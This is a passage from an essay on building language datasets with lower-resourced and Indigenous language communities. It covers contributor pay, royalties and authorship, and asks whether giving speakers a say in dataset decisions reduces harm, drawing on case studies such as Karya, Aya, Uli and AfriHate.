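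The organisers have committed to providing training and advice for a handful of projects, but according to AIthropology Lab, UNESCO itself stresses that such projects need sustained resources. The meeting's conclusions are not binding. Microsoft helped convene the meeting, but the published accounts describe no obligation for it to follow a data commons' rules or to stop training on Indigenous languages it finds online. *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, reports that one theme of The GovLab's own webinar on the subject was that large institutions need to "walk the talk" when they support Indigenous communities.

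The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI) released a framework for language datasets in July. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* describes it as a roadmap that communities can adapt to their own goals. The framework helps them assess how well AI represents their language, work out what data each kind of tool would need, and protect their ownership and consent. CODI plans to turn it into a practical toolkit.

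A community could use the framework to decide what to ask for, but no company or government has to agree to it. Lelapa's contract for ten hours of isiXhosa is much more modest, but it obliges a specific organisation to spend specific funds on creating more data.

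## Payment, credit and other shared benefits

A dataset's benefits are shared when speakers receive part of the value it creates. These benefits can go to the people who did the work or to everyone who speaks the language. For example, the fees that companies pay for Lelapa's isiXhosa recordings must fund more data. That may help isiXhosa speakers in general, but the published terms set nothing aside for the eight people who read the sentences aloud.

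### Six kinds of benefit

| Benefit | Who usually gets it | When | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Individual contributors | Soon after the work | The buyer reuses the data for years and owes nothing more |
| Royalties (a share of later sales) | Contributors, or a fund for the community | After a sale | Nobody buys the data |
| Authorship | The few contributors who help with the research | On publication | It has little value outside research |
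| Training and jobs | Some contributors | During the project or later | The skilled jobs go to other people |
| Access to the data | Anyone with the skills and equipment to use it | On release | Outside companies gain more from it than speakers do |
| Useful tools | Potentially everyone who speaks the language | Often years later | Nobody builds the tool, or it works badly |

Wages and tools are poor substitutes for each other. An annotator needs income now, which a speech recogniser that may exist in five years doesn't provide. Her wages also don't help a neighbour who needs the recogniser. If the money comes from within the community, as with Vavanagi's prize pool, speakers as a group are no richer.

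In *Guarani AI*, Valdez Sanabria and Auyanet describe how a project can struggle to offer participants immediate benefits. The Paraguayan news outlet El Surti organises *mingas*, gatherings for collective work, at which people record Guaraní for Mozilla's Common Voice. The organisers found that recording could be slow and tedious and "even feel extractive", and that the benefits were often indirect and long-term. Recording together helped, and at one gathering the organisers gave out copies of their magazine. El Surti hopes the recordings will improve its transcription and a chatbot for its subscribers, but participants who never subscribe might use neither.

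### A survey of people who work on these languages

Marivate writes that annotators for lower-resourced languages often work without pay, but does not measure how often. In *Building Better* (2025), Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad give some figures from a survey. They advertised it between June and October 2024 on X, LinkedIn, Google Groups and the Slack channels of research communities, and by direct email. The 81 respondents worked on more than 70 languages, including Welsh, Setswana and Yoreme Nokki. Of the respondents, 57% had worked on academic projects, 12% in industry and 31% in both. Almost half had created data and a third had annotated it.

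More than 67% of respondents (about 55 people, if everyone answered the question) said they had at least once gone without proper credit, which could mean pay or recognition such as authorship. Among those who had spent between a day and over a month annotating, 40% reported negative experiences because they had not received adequate pay or recognition. Some had received company merchandise for months of work. Others complained that more prominent researchers had taken first authorship of papers despite contributing little or nothing.

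The 67% is a share of people, not projects, so someone who went uncredited on one project out of ten counts the same as someone who was never credited. The 40% applies to only part of the sample, so it represents at most 32 people.

Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge a risk of selection bias, but its direction is hard to guess. People with a grievance had more reason to answer, but those who had left the field after a bad experience were less likely to see the survey. More than 90% of respondents gave their names, which may have made some reluctant to criticise powerful colleagues. The survey also went out through researchers' own networks, so it probably didn't reach contributors outside them, such as a farmer who had recorded sentences in return for a phone voucher.

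The survey shows that dozens of people have experienced this problem, including people who know how academic credit is supposed to work. It can't show how common the problem is among speakers in general.

### Why volunteers can be easier to exploit

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money, may be poorly paid, but they see the pay before they start and can leave if it is too low. Such platforms have few speakers of most lower-resourced languages, so researchers turn to personal contacts and volunteer communities. Ousidhoum and colleagues think these relationships can build trust but also carry a significant risk of exploitation and emotional manipulation. A friend or senior colleague may ask for help without offering set pay, a contract or a limit on hours.

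Organisers had told some respondents that their work would help speakers of their language and that this should be reward enough. This appeal to duty is hard to refuse because the work often does help. If nobody labels the data, the next system may well leave the language out. Sixty percent of respondents wanted to build technology for their own languages, and people with that motivation are the easiest to persuade to work unpaid.

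Other organisers appealed to prestige, telling junior researchers that membership of an online community was an honour and would look good on a CV. Membership sometimes does help a CV, but students have little way of knowing in advance whether it will. Both small research groups and large technology companies made such appeals, which are harder to excuse in companies because they pay their engineers even when those engineers love languages.

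Defenders of volunteer projects can reply that volunteers gain skills, colleagues and publications, which may be worth more to them than a small fee. Masakhane's members found mentors, and more than ten went on to publish workshop papers. Some projects also have no money and would have to close if they had to pay everyone. This is a good defence of a project whose volunteers want to become researchers and get a real chance to do so, but a weak one if they label sentences for a month and never hear from the team again.

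The survey did not compare volunteers with workers on paid platforms, so it can't show which group fares worse overall. Paid data work also has a bad record. In 2023, TIME reported on a visit by Manu Chopra, then a researcher at Microsoft, to a data company in Mumbai. The annotators told him they earned just under 40 US cents an hour. He conservatively estimated that the data they were annotating sold for ten times that.

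### How Aya credited its contributors

In 2023, Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere, began recruiting volunteers for Aya, a project to build a multilingual chatbot model. It asked people fluent in languages other than English to help "make sure no language is left behind" (Cohere For AI, 2023). Volunteers wrote prompts with suitable answers, from which a model can learn to follow instructions, and corrected other people's examples. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered and that the finished dataset had 204,114 examples in 65 languages.

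The main form of everyday credit was a points system. A new example earned two points, and rating and editing an existing one earned up to three. A leaderboard showed daily, weekly and total scores, which users could filter by language. The organisers also posted gifts to committed volunteers, but the carriers they tried could not deliver to Somalia or Yemen. They sent none to Palestine either, where shipping would have cost an estimated 294 dollars per T-shirt, equal to the pay for almost 59 hours of work at five dollars an hour.

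Some volunteers gained much more. They could lead the work on one language as Language Ambassadors, and experienced researchers mentored junior ones. The paper has 33 authors, 14 of whom list the volunteer community as their affiliation. Those 14 are less than half a percent of the people who registered, though many of the others may have written only a few examples.

A later booklet, Cohere For AI's *Accelerating multilingual AI through open science*, describes the participants as over 3,000 "independent researchers". The term costs Cohere nothing, and it is generous, since the project deliberately welcomed people with no background in AI and some contributed together with their grandparents.

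Singh and colleagues write that ideals of community, identity and social justice, not money, motivated the contributors. This is plausible because the project was unpaid, which gave people who needed money a reason not to join. More than two-thirds of registered users were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. Lack of pay may partly explain this imbalance, though the paper does not test this.

Aya's terms were at least clear. Cohere asked for volunteers and released the dataset under a licence that lets them use it too. The ambassador for Malagasy planned to use the dataset at events where people would build voice apps for speakers who cannot read. But the licence also permits commercial use, so any company can profit from the examples without paying the people who wrote them.

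### When annotators should become authors

Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend paying annotators properly and agreeing on the rules for authorship before a project starts. They would make everyone who helps to create the dataset an author, including people who curate data or design the annotation, as well as those who write the paper. Organisers should also tell annotators that they can become co-authors by making a meaningful contribution to at least one of these tasks:

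- curating data or designing experiments
- running experiments or analysing errors in their language
- testing how a system for their language performs when part of it is removed
- writing part of the paper, such as the survey of earlier work
- explaining the data, for example by choosing culturally relevant examples or describing problems that came up during annotation

The last item matters most for speakers without research training. A nurse who can explain why two annotators read a Hausa sentence differently contributes knowledge the researchers may lack. But someone who only labels sentences, even 5,000 of them, would not clearly qualify as an author under these criteria, so authorship cannot replace pay.

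Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, let contributors choose between money and co-authorship. Their benchmark contains more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, and the offer applied to people who supplied material that was not already public. The basic rate rises from 50 cents a question for 300 to 500 questions to 70 cents for more than 1,200. Contributors get five cents more per question if the exam papers need manual work, and another 5% or 10% depending on how many subjects they cover. Someone who delivers 1,000 such questions in three subjects earns:

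1,000 × (0.65 + 0.05) × 1.10 = 770 dollars

Above 2,000 questions, the rate falls to 50 dollars for each extra thousand, or five cents a question. The hourly wage therefore depends on how quickly someone can find and prepare the exams.

The choice is useful because a doctoral student might prefer authorship and a schoolteacher the 770 dollars. It is less fair to someone who collects a thousand questions and also helps analyse the errors. Under the criteria of Ousidhoum and colleagues, that person should get both authorship and payment.

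### Karya's wages and royalties

Chopra later co-founded Karya, an Indian non-profit that pays people to record, transcribe and check data on their phones. TIME reported that its workers earned at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, with a 50% bonus if their recordings passed a check. A teacher called Chandrika earned about $31 for some six hours of reading Kannada aloud, roughly what she made in a month of teaching after bus fares.

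In *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025), Karya's founder describes how it shares revenue with workers. He says that when a client such as Google pays 100 dollars for a dataset, about 75 goes to the workers and 25 covers Karya's costs. The client does not usually buy exclusive rights, so Karya can sell the same data to Microsoft for another 100 dollars. All of that goes to the workers as royalties, divided by the hours each person worked. A client who wants exclusive rights might pay ten times as much. Chopra expects more clients to want exclusive rights as datasets become more specialised, which would leave Karya with less to resell.

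At the time of the TIME report, Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 workers, an average of $29 each. Its average worker had earned about $27 in wages. Royalties could therefore make a real difference to those who received them, but only about one worker in eight did.

| Date | Workers | Total wages | Average per worker | Total royalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 30,000 | Nearly $800,000 | $27 | $116,000 |
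| January 2026 | 134,565 | Over $3.2 million | About $24 | No figure |
| July 2026 | Over 200,000 | $4.42 million | At most $22 | No figure |

The 2026 figures come from Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) and its website. They count everyone who has joined the platform, which may include people who have done no work yet. Even so, Karya has grown mainly by reaching more people, and the average worker has still earned very little in total. In 2023, the tuberculosis project that Chandrika worked on had only about six hours of tasks per person. Karya limited each worker's lifetime earnings to $1,500 so that others could get work, but none of its 30,000 workers had reached the limit.

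Some workers have since done much better. Karya's annual report profiles people who have earned between 333 and 3,000 dollars, though organisations tend to choose their successes for such reports. NDTV reports rates of 10 dollars an hour for more advanced tasks and up to 25 for complex language work. Karya trains people for such tasks. It attributes the success of its top 1% of earners to steady work and promotion to better-paid tasks, so training is most valuable when enough work follows.

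Karya also reports that its work raised workers' annual incomes by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 financial year, compared with what they said they had earned before. Many had earned very little, so a small sum could be a large percentage increase. Karya describes itself as "helpful for most of our workers and consequential for some of them".

The royalties are harder to assess. Karya promises that workers earn them whenever anyone uses their data, which is broader than the resale scheme Chopra described. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, an opinion piece by two academics in an economics department, calls the payments thin. It points out that companies prefer to buy data outright, and that it is hard to tell whose data contributed to which product once a developer has mixed recordings into a large collection and trained a model.

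Releasing a dataset openly also makes it difficult to share revenue with the people who contributed to it. About 48,000 people contributed to Karya's Project Vaani, a large dataset of Indian dialects that is free for anyone to use. The contributors received wages and local developers got the data, but Karya can hardly charge further clients for recordings they can download for free, which leaves little to produce royalties. Koch and Giunchiglia see the same difficulty in Masakhane's open data, which anyone can exploit, and call for stronger norms on sharing revenue.

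Karya's model also depends on donors. In 2023, grants paid the salaries of all 24 full-time employees, which made it easier to pass most of the clients' money to workers. Although the workers own the data in principle, clients usually decide what data to buy. Karya's workers are fluent and well paid, but their ownership seems to give them mainly income and little power over what happens to the data.

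People who never worked for Karya can benefit from the resulting tools. Karya says that its work with more than 400 native Bhili speakers led to the first complete language systems in Bhili, and that ten million speakers can now get farming advice in the language. Karya does not say how many of them use the advice, which would be a better measure of the benefit.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 speakers each record for 10 hours at $5 an hour. The organisation hiring them pays $5,000 in wages and later sells the dataset for $50,000. It could pay only the wages, add a 30% royalty for the contributors, or put the same 30% into a fund for the whole community.

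| Arrangement | Each contributor gets | The fund gets | The organisation keeps, before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | $50 | Nothing | $45,000 |
| Wages and a 30% royalty | $200 | Nothing | $30,000 |
| Wages and a 30% community fund | $50 | $15,000 | $30,000 |

The royalty raises the contributors' pay from $5 to $20 an hour. The fund gives them nothing extra as individuals, but it can help people who took no part. In a community of 20,000, dividing it equally would give each person 75 cents, so it makes more sense to spend it on something everyone can use, such as recording equipment for a school. If a few well-connected people decide what to buy, the fund may benefit only them.

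If nothing sells, each contributor still has 50 dollars in all three cases, and the organisation loses the 5,000 dollars it paid them, along with its other costs. The royalty and the fund are both worth nothing, but neither has cost the speakers anything.

This changes if the organisation offers a royalty in exchange for lower wages. At three dollars an hour, each contributor would get 30 dollars for certain and another 150 if the dataset earned 50,000. They would give up 20 dollars for a chance of 150, which pays off on average only if the chance is better than 20/150, or about 13%. The organisation probably knows the chance much better than they do. Someone with a medical debt may also need the 20 dollars now, however good the odds are. A royalty is much safer for speakers as an addition to a full wage than as a replacement for part of it.

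Karya's rule would be even more generous. If the whole 50,000 dollars came from resales, each contributor would get another 500 dollars. Karya can afford this because the first client has already covered its costs. An organisation that pays for a dataset itself and then looks for buyers would never recover its money under this rule.

The organisation could also split the 30%, giving each contributor 75 dollars and the fund 7,500. Contributors may well prefer the royalty and their neighbours may prefer the fund, so agreeing on the split before recording starts would be sensible.

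## Whether involvement reduces harm

Lignos and colleagues claim that involving speakers can lower the risk of harm, but a say in decisions does not affect every harm in the same way. *Harm to contributors* happens while people make the dataset, for example when organisers don't pay or credit them, or expose their private speech. A speaker who is paid well for her recordings can still be harmed by what a company builds with them. *Harm from faulty systems* happens when developers train or test a system on wrong or unrepresentative data and it then fails the people who speak the language. *Harm from misuse* happens when a dataset or system works but somebody uses it against the speakers' interests.

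| Harm | How a say in decisions could lower it | How a say could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| To contributors | Speakers limit hours and upsetting material, and keep private speech out | Speakers take on more work and stress, and neighbours may blame them if something goes wrong |
| From faulty systems | Speakers notice missing dialects and bad categories while there is still time to change them | Influential speakers impose their own dialect or prejudices, or long discussions leave less money for data |
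| From misuse | Speakers refuse dangerous uses or stop the project | Trusted local people attract more recordings, and the better system is also more useful to the police |

Reducing one harm can increase another. If a town insists that a speech recogniser cover its dialect, residents will have an easier time with the hospital's phone line, but the police will also find it easier to search their calls.

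The best evidence of harm from faulty systems comes from varieties of English. Smith and colleagues review an experiment in which native speakers of eight non-standard varieties judged a chatbot's replies to messages in their own variety. Those replies were 22% worse for demeaning content, 16% worse for stereotyping and 12% worse for condescension than replies to standard English. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on automated moderation, there are almost no native-speaker datasets on scams, coercion or grooming outside a few languages. Most studies of involvement and harm are about abuse and stereotypes, so they cover only some of the harms a faulty system can cause.

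### Uli and the people who receive the abuse

Uli is a browser tool that hides abusive posts from its user. To build its training data, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech and its partners involved people the tool was meant to protect. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews and group discussions in 2021 with more than thirty activists and researchers who worked on gender and minority rights in South Asia.

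These people influenced more than the labels. Some suggested treating Indian English as a separate language, so the dataset covers Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. They listed slurs that the team used to find abusive tweets. They also said they could accept a tool that hid too much, at least for content like hate speech, if it spared the person under attack.

That choice makes sense for Uli because a post it hides by mistake disappears from only one user's screen. If a platform used the same model to delete posts for everyone, its mistakes would harm people who had written nothing abusive. The activists' decision could therefore protect one group and harm another, depending on who uses the model.

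The team picked roughly 8,000 tweets in each language, and four of its members spent three months working out the labels. They then had pairs of outside activists and researchers label a hundred tweets and discuss their differences. People had been imagining different contexts. The same insult might look like gendered abuse to someone who pictured a woman receiving it and like ordinary rudeness to someone who pictured a man. The team therefore split the question in two: whether a tweet was gendered abuse when aimed at a woman or an LGBTQ person, and whether it was gendered abuse when not aimed at either.

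The sixteen annotators who stayed until the end knew the abuse at first hand, but they still disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.26 for one of the abuse questions in English to 0.72 for explicit language in Tamil. Some of the disagreement was probably confusion. A tweet that counts as gendered abuse even when it isn't aimed at a woman or an LGBTQ person should normally also count when it is. Yet one Hindi annotator marked 412 tweets as abuse when not aimed at such a person but not when aimed at one, and one Tamil annotator did the same for 234. The paper's explanations of the two questions also appear to be swapped.

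The better of two models trained on the data had F1 scores between 70 and 90 out of 100, depending on the language and question. Software can therefore learn to imitate the activists' majority view, but no outsiders labelled the same tweets, so there is no way to tell whether the activists' labels were better than anyone else's. Arora and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem that made this comparison for hate speech on Twitter, and classifiers trained on activists' labels outperformed those trained on amateurs' labels. This supports choosing annotators who know the subject, whether or not they have a say in the project.

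### How Tattle treated its contributors

*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) follows two later Tattle projects: a list of more than 650 slurs and a set of 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing the safety of language models. Contributors again changed the design. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as a job, and suggested "profession" as an extra category. For the prompts, they helped choose one of the two topics and argued that it should be sexual violence rather than "sex-related crimes".

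Involving the people most affected by abuse also means showing them more of it. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Arora and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in Uli's focus groups associated online harassment with fatigue, panic and anxiety. Tattle limited sessions on the prompts to 90 minutes once a week, locked the documents between sessions and offered counselling. Partly because of feedback from earlier contributors, it also had people work in groups so that nobody faced the material alone. This is a fairly clear case of contributors improving how a project treated people.

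Tattle paid 1,200 rupees an hour (about 13.50 dollars), roughly ten times the usual rate in the Indian industry, and shared out the money left over at the end. Nobody measured whether contributors were less distressed than they would have been on an ordinary annotation project. The approach was also expensive, and Tattle doubted that anyone would pay for a much larger dataset made the same way. The funder had accepted its bid only as a pilot.

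Contributors were less interested in governing the data. Most thought decisions about dealing with social media companies were outside their expertise and should be left to Tattle. Several would have let the companies use the slur list for free if doing so protected even a few more people. One said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option". Another questioned the licence and wanted more independence from the industry, but she was an exception. Tattle had still not decided how to govern the datasets collectively, partly because its contributors kept changing and many had more urgent problems, including physical violence.

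### AfriHate and harmless speech

In northern Nigeria the word *aboki* means "friend", but in the south it can be an insult. A keyword filter that blocked it to catch insults in the south would also block friendly messages in the north. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) found this difference in meaning while collecting tweets in 15 African languages for *AfriHate*. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and a native speaker for each language checked the quality. Agreement between labellers, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu.

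The best model trained on these labels had an average F1 of 78. GPT-4o, which much better models have since replaced, reached about 71 when given 20 labelled examples. This shows that native speakers' labels were useful for training, but not what difference involving them made, because Muhammad and colleagues did not train a model on outsiders' labels for the same tweets.

Data collected by native speakers can also leave a model bad at recognizing harmless speech. Only 180 of the 3,901 tweets in the Twi dataset are neutral, because the Twi speakers who collected them looked for hateful and abusive posts. A model trained on Twi alone had an F1 of 22 for neutral tweets, and training it on all 15 languages raised this only to 40. These scores reflect both harmless tweets that the model flagged and hostile tweets that it passed, so they don't show how often it would wrongly silence people.

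Even a fairly accurate classifier can wrongly flag a lot of harmless speech. Suppose people write 100,000 posts a day in some language and 2,000 of them are abusive. A system that catches 80% of the abuse and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag:

2,000 × 0.80 = 1,600 abusive posts

98,000 × 0.05 = 4,900 harmless posts

About three quarters of the flagged posts are harmless, a problem that a test set of mostly abusive posts would hide. Muhammad and colleagues state that nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should be involved in any decision. A platform that ignored this advice could do harm even with carefully labelled data.

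Another risk is reducing several people's labels to one by majority vote, as AfriHate and the Uli classifier tests did. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines the effect on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset whose posts target groups such as Muslims and LGBTQ people. Three attempts to correct the resulting models did not restore their accuracy on disputed posts. The paper concludes that the annotators need to include members of these groups. But adding them does little good if the other annotators can still outvote them. AfriHate and Uli at least publish the individual labels.

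### Stereotypes that researchers had not listed

Developers test models for prejudice with lists of stereotypes, and a model can look harmless if the list omits stereotypes it has learned. For *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (Dev, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a team led by Google researchers asked students at public universities in four regions of India to write down stereotypes they knew. Each participant received 1,000 rupees. The 655 usable responses produced more than 2,000 stereotypes and about 500 names for groups of people that two earlier resources had missed. Those resources, which relied on researchers' lists and a language model, covered only 27 such names between them.

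To see whether the additions mattered, the researchers gave four models pairs of sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake". Neither sentence implies the other, so a model that infers one from the other is relying on a stereotype. With the earlier lists of regional stereotypes, the models did this in 6% to 9% of cases. Adding the students' stereotypes raised the figure for the same models to between 11% and 16%, because the test now detected more of their prejudices.

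*AfriStereo* (Le Beux, Audu and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods to collect 1,163 stereotypes from 107 unpaid volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria. Nine of the eleven models tested were significantly more likely to prefer a stereotype to its opposite. The volunteers came through social media and personal networks, so most lived in cities.

Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, reached a wider range of people by telephone, interviewing 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in their preferred languages. Most interviewers could not write those languages well enough to take notes, so they wrote the answers in English and professional linguists translated them back. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English, so some of the harm that speakers described may have been lost before anyone tested a model.

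The team used the same kind of sentence test on six models. Gemini 3 Pro made stereotypical inferences in 36% of the English tests with Kenyan stereotypes, compared with 24% for the older Gemini 2.5, and it also had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5 for the other three countries. In the team's results, models stereotyped more in the African language than in English in 17 of 24 comparisons, including every comparison for Akan and Hausa, so a developer who tested only in English would usually have underestimated the problem. Verma and colleagues instead stress that models often stereotyped more in English.

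These studies give good evidence that people who live in a society know prejudices that outsiders leave off their lists. They don't show that anyone was harmed less. For that, a developer would have to use the list to improve a model, and the improvement would have to carry over from odd test sentences about cake to things people really ask. Respondents also had little power. They could name any stereotype they liked, which most annotators can't do, but Google's researchers and their partners decided how to use the answers.

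### Labelling religious violence without religion

Local, fluent people can still build a dataset with categories that don't fit the material, as happened in a Bangladeshi project. *Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making* (Rifat, Safir et al., 2024) examines a team that had labelled 6,046 Bangla comments on YouTube videos about religious violence. The two students who led the work took four of their five categories from a 1990 paper on cultural violence by the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung. No category dealt with religion. Annotators scored each comment from 0 for peaceful to 4 for calls to kill or attack, without seeing which video it came from.

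Annotators were unsure how to handle comments such as "May Allah destroy them", which could be a threat, a curse or a prayer. They looked up unfamiliar religious terms online instead of asking Hindu or Muslim scholars. They disagreed on more than 1,200 comments, and religious language was a major cause. The leaders settled these cases by majority.

The work also upset the annotators. A Hindu annotator recognised the incident behind a set of hateful comments, even though the leaders had removed the context, and felt horrible about what people thought of Hindus. Some Muslim annotators seem to have rated comments against Hindus as more violent than Hindu annotators did, perhaps because they were trying too hard to be fair. However, the leaders paid the annotators and moved deadlines when annotators had exams.

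The leaders were Bangladeshi students, one Hindu and one Muslim, who spoke the language and knew the conflicts. They imported Galtung's categories because they expected academics in their field to accept them, and as undergraduates they often hesitated to question their supervisors. Power over decisions might have helped by letting people use what they already knew. This is a guess, because nobody relabelled the comments with a category for religion to see whether disagreement or distress fell.

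### World Wide Dishes

World Wide Dishes, a dataset of descriptions and pictures of 765 dishes from 106 countries, provides some of the clearest evidence that participants' decisions improve a dataset. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers in focus groups suggested extra questions for the project's form, such as what time of day people eat a dish and with which utensils. Although the organisers came from several of the regions themselves, they write that they would not have known to ask many of these questions. Local "community ambassadors" also insisted that the website work on slow 2G phone connections, which let more people contribute.

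In *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) compared World Wide Dishes with World Cuisines, a larger dataset built from Wikipedia and related sites. They found 462 dishes that World Cuisines lacked, though some may be the same dishes spelled differently. World Cuisines had ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which was assigned to many countries and illustrated with a picture of potatoes with truffle. World Wide Dishes had separate entries for three Nigerian pottages.

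Reviewers from five African countries and the United States then looked at pictures of local dishes made by three image generators, all now old. Many of the pictures were wrong, and some were insulting. The project shows that participants improved the data and spotted bad pictures, but it doesn't show that their involvement led to better pictures, because nobody used the dataset to make a better generator. Wrong pictures of food are also a milder harm than a moderation system that silences people or a translation that misleads a patient.

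### What the studies have in common

The table separates what each study found from what readers might assume it found.

| Study | Speakers found what others had missed | Better system than one built without them | Fewer people harmed | Speakers' share in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uli | Yes | Not tested | Not measured | Some, over labels and the tool's aims |
| AfriHate | Yes | Not tested | Not measured | Held mainly by researchers, many of them from Africa |
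| Stereotypes in India | Yes | Not tested | Not measured | They chose what to report |
| SAFARI | Yes | Not tested | Not measured | Local partners helped to shape the survey |
| Religious violence | Yes, though mostly too late | Not tested | No, some annotators suffered | Two local leaders decided |
| World Wide Dishes | Yes | Not tested | Not measured | Considerable, over what to collect |

Other experiments, such as the comparison of MasakhaNER with WikiAnn, have shown that labels from fluent speakers can improve a system. But as of 2026, there seems to be no published study comparing the harm done in everyday use by two systems, one built by a team that gave speakers a share in decisions and one built by a team that did not. Independent evidence on participatory projects is limited in general. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps 131 such projects worldwide, reports persistent gaps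 in confirmation by outside sources.

Most of the findings also depend on who the speakers were and what they knew. Any northern Nigerian could have explained *aboki*, and the Indian students could report stereotypes through a questionnaire alone. Waseem's activists gave better labels because they understood the abuse. A company could get the same knowledge by hiring such people and listening carefully, without giving them any say in its decisions.

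The best evidence that participants gained power comes from projects in which they changed the task, as when Tattle's contributors added a category or World Wide Dishes' volunteers added questions. The organisers could still have ignored them, so these cases are evidence of influence but not of a right to decide. Influence is still relevant to power, because people who expect nobody to listen may not speak up. There are also limits to what some participants can influence. In *Participation in AI*, Prabhakar, Arora and Arora (2025) argue from one project's experience that parts of the technical work will always be hard for participants to follow. They think participants can trust a process anyway, but people cannot object to a design choice they don't know about.

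### When a system works and someone uses it against its speakers

Better data makes misuse easier. Speech recognition lets a small office search thousands of hours of calls that would otherwise need many listeners. Speakers of a language have some protection from this until speech recognition works in their language. Intelligence agencies have long wanted to overcome this limit. In the 2010s IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, ran a programme called Babel to make recorded speech searchable in languages such as Pashto, Zulu and Guaraní. Some of the speakers who contributed recordings may have approved of the programme's aims, but the people whose calls an analyst later searches have no say.

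Dialect data can affect individuals. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has used software to help judge whether applicants without papers speak the dialect of the place they say they come from. Recordings from more speakers could make such software fairer to honest applicants, but could also help officials reject people whom the speakers would have wanted to protect.

Synthetic voices carry a similar risk. A synthetic voice in a small language can read medical advice aloud to someone who cannot read. A scammer can also use the technology to call an elderly woman, imitate her grandson and ask for money. She has little reason to be suspicious if no machine has spoken her language before.

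Tools built to detect abuse can also help censors. In AfriHate's Tigrinya data, about three quarters of the hateful tweets have a political target. A model trained to detect these tweets could alert moderators to incitement, but a government could adapt the same model to find critics.

Contributors are also at risk. Sheppard and colleagues discuss this for queer speakers, who are not defined by a language but face many of the same choices. A non-binary gender label next to a recording can reveal the speaker's gender to relatives or employers who did not know it. Developers have also tried to build "gaydar" systems meant to identify queer people, and a public collection of queer speech could give them data.

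In a small language community, ordinary labels may be enough to identify someone. Take a language with 2,000 speakers in ten villages. If a dataset records each contributor's gender, village and one of five age groups, an average combination fits:

2,000 / (2 × 10 × 5) = 20 people

If one speaker in ten contributed, only about two of those 20 are in the dataset, and anyone from the village will probably recognise their voices. Leaving out the labels would protect contributors a little, but then nobody could check whether the system works worse for old women in the northern villages. A project has to choose between the risk that contributors are identified and the risk that poor performance goes unnoticed. Contributors have a strong claim to make that choice, since they bear the first risk and many of their neighbours bear the second.

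### Has community control prevented misuse?

Te Hiku Media probably comes closest to preventing harmful use, because it kept its Māori recordings and can cut off users of its tools. That gives it a real chance to stop a police force or a scammer from using those tools. But anyone can run OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on other audio labelled as Māori, without asking Te Hiku.

None of the studies in this section reports a case of speakers blocking surveillance, fraud or censorship. This is weak evidence against community control, because none of the studies was designed to look for such cases and few communities have controlled a dataset for long. Prevented misuse is also hard to detect, since a security company that reads a strict licence and looks for data elsewhere may never tell anyone.

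Control only works if the people who have it want to stop the misuse and are able to. Speakers may prefer an open release, as the people who recorded stuttered speech for StammerTalk and most of Tattle's contributors did. A community's own leaders may want to monitor dissidents. And many licences deal with money rather than purpose. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, for example, a police force in a developing country could apparently use recordings for free. A veto over purposes would offer more protection, provided the community still held the only copy.

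For some datasets, the safest decision is not to release them or not to make them at all. Speakers who are involved only as annotators cannot make that decision, because others have already decided by the time they join. This is a good reason to expect that giving speakers a say in such decisions reduces misuse, although nobody has yet shown that it does.

### An experiment that would settle more

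A funder that already pays for many datasets could test whether involvement reduces harm by varying who makes the decisions. Suppose it wants data for detecting abuse in ten languages. For each language, it recruits forty fluent speakers with a suitable mix of dialects and randomly splits them into two teams of twenty. Both teams get the same hourly pay, training and total budget.

One team only annotates, following instructions from experienced outside designers. The other has the same designers as advisers but holds a majority of votes on the sources, labels, working conditions and release. It pays for its meetings from its budget, so it will probably label fewer posts. The comparison should include this drawback of participation.

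| Outcome | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by dialect | Train the same model on each dataset and score it separately for each dialect | A team that wrote the test would have an advantage |
| Wrongly flagged harmless speech | Count harmless posts that each system flags, first in a test and then with real users | Speakers disagree about what is harmless |
| Contributors' treatment | Have independent interviewers ask about hours, credit, distress and whether people would take part again | People who enjoyed having a say may rate everything more highly |
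| Later misuse | Record requests, refusals and known uses for at least five years | Misuse is rare and often secret |

A separate panel that includes speakers of every dialect should write the test. Otherwise each system would probably do best on its own team's idea of abuse, and the experiment would only show that the teams had different ideas. Where the panel disagrees, the researchers should report results for each side instead of taking a majority vote.

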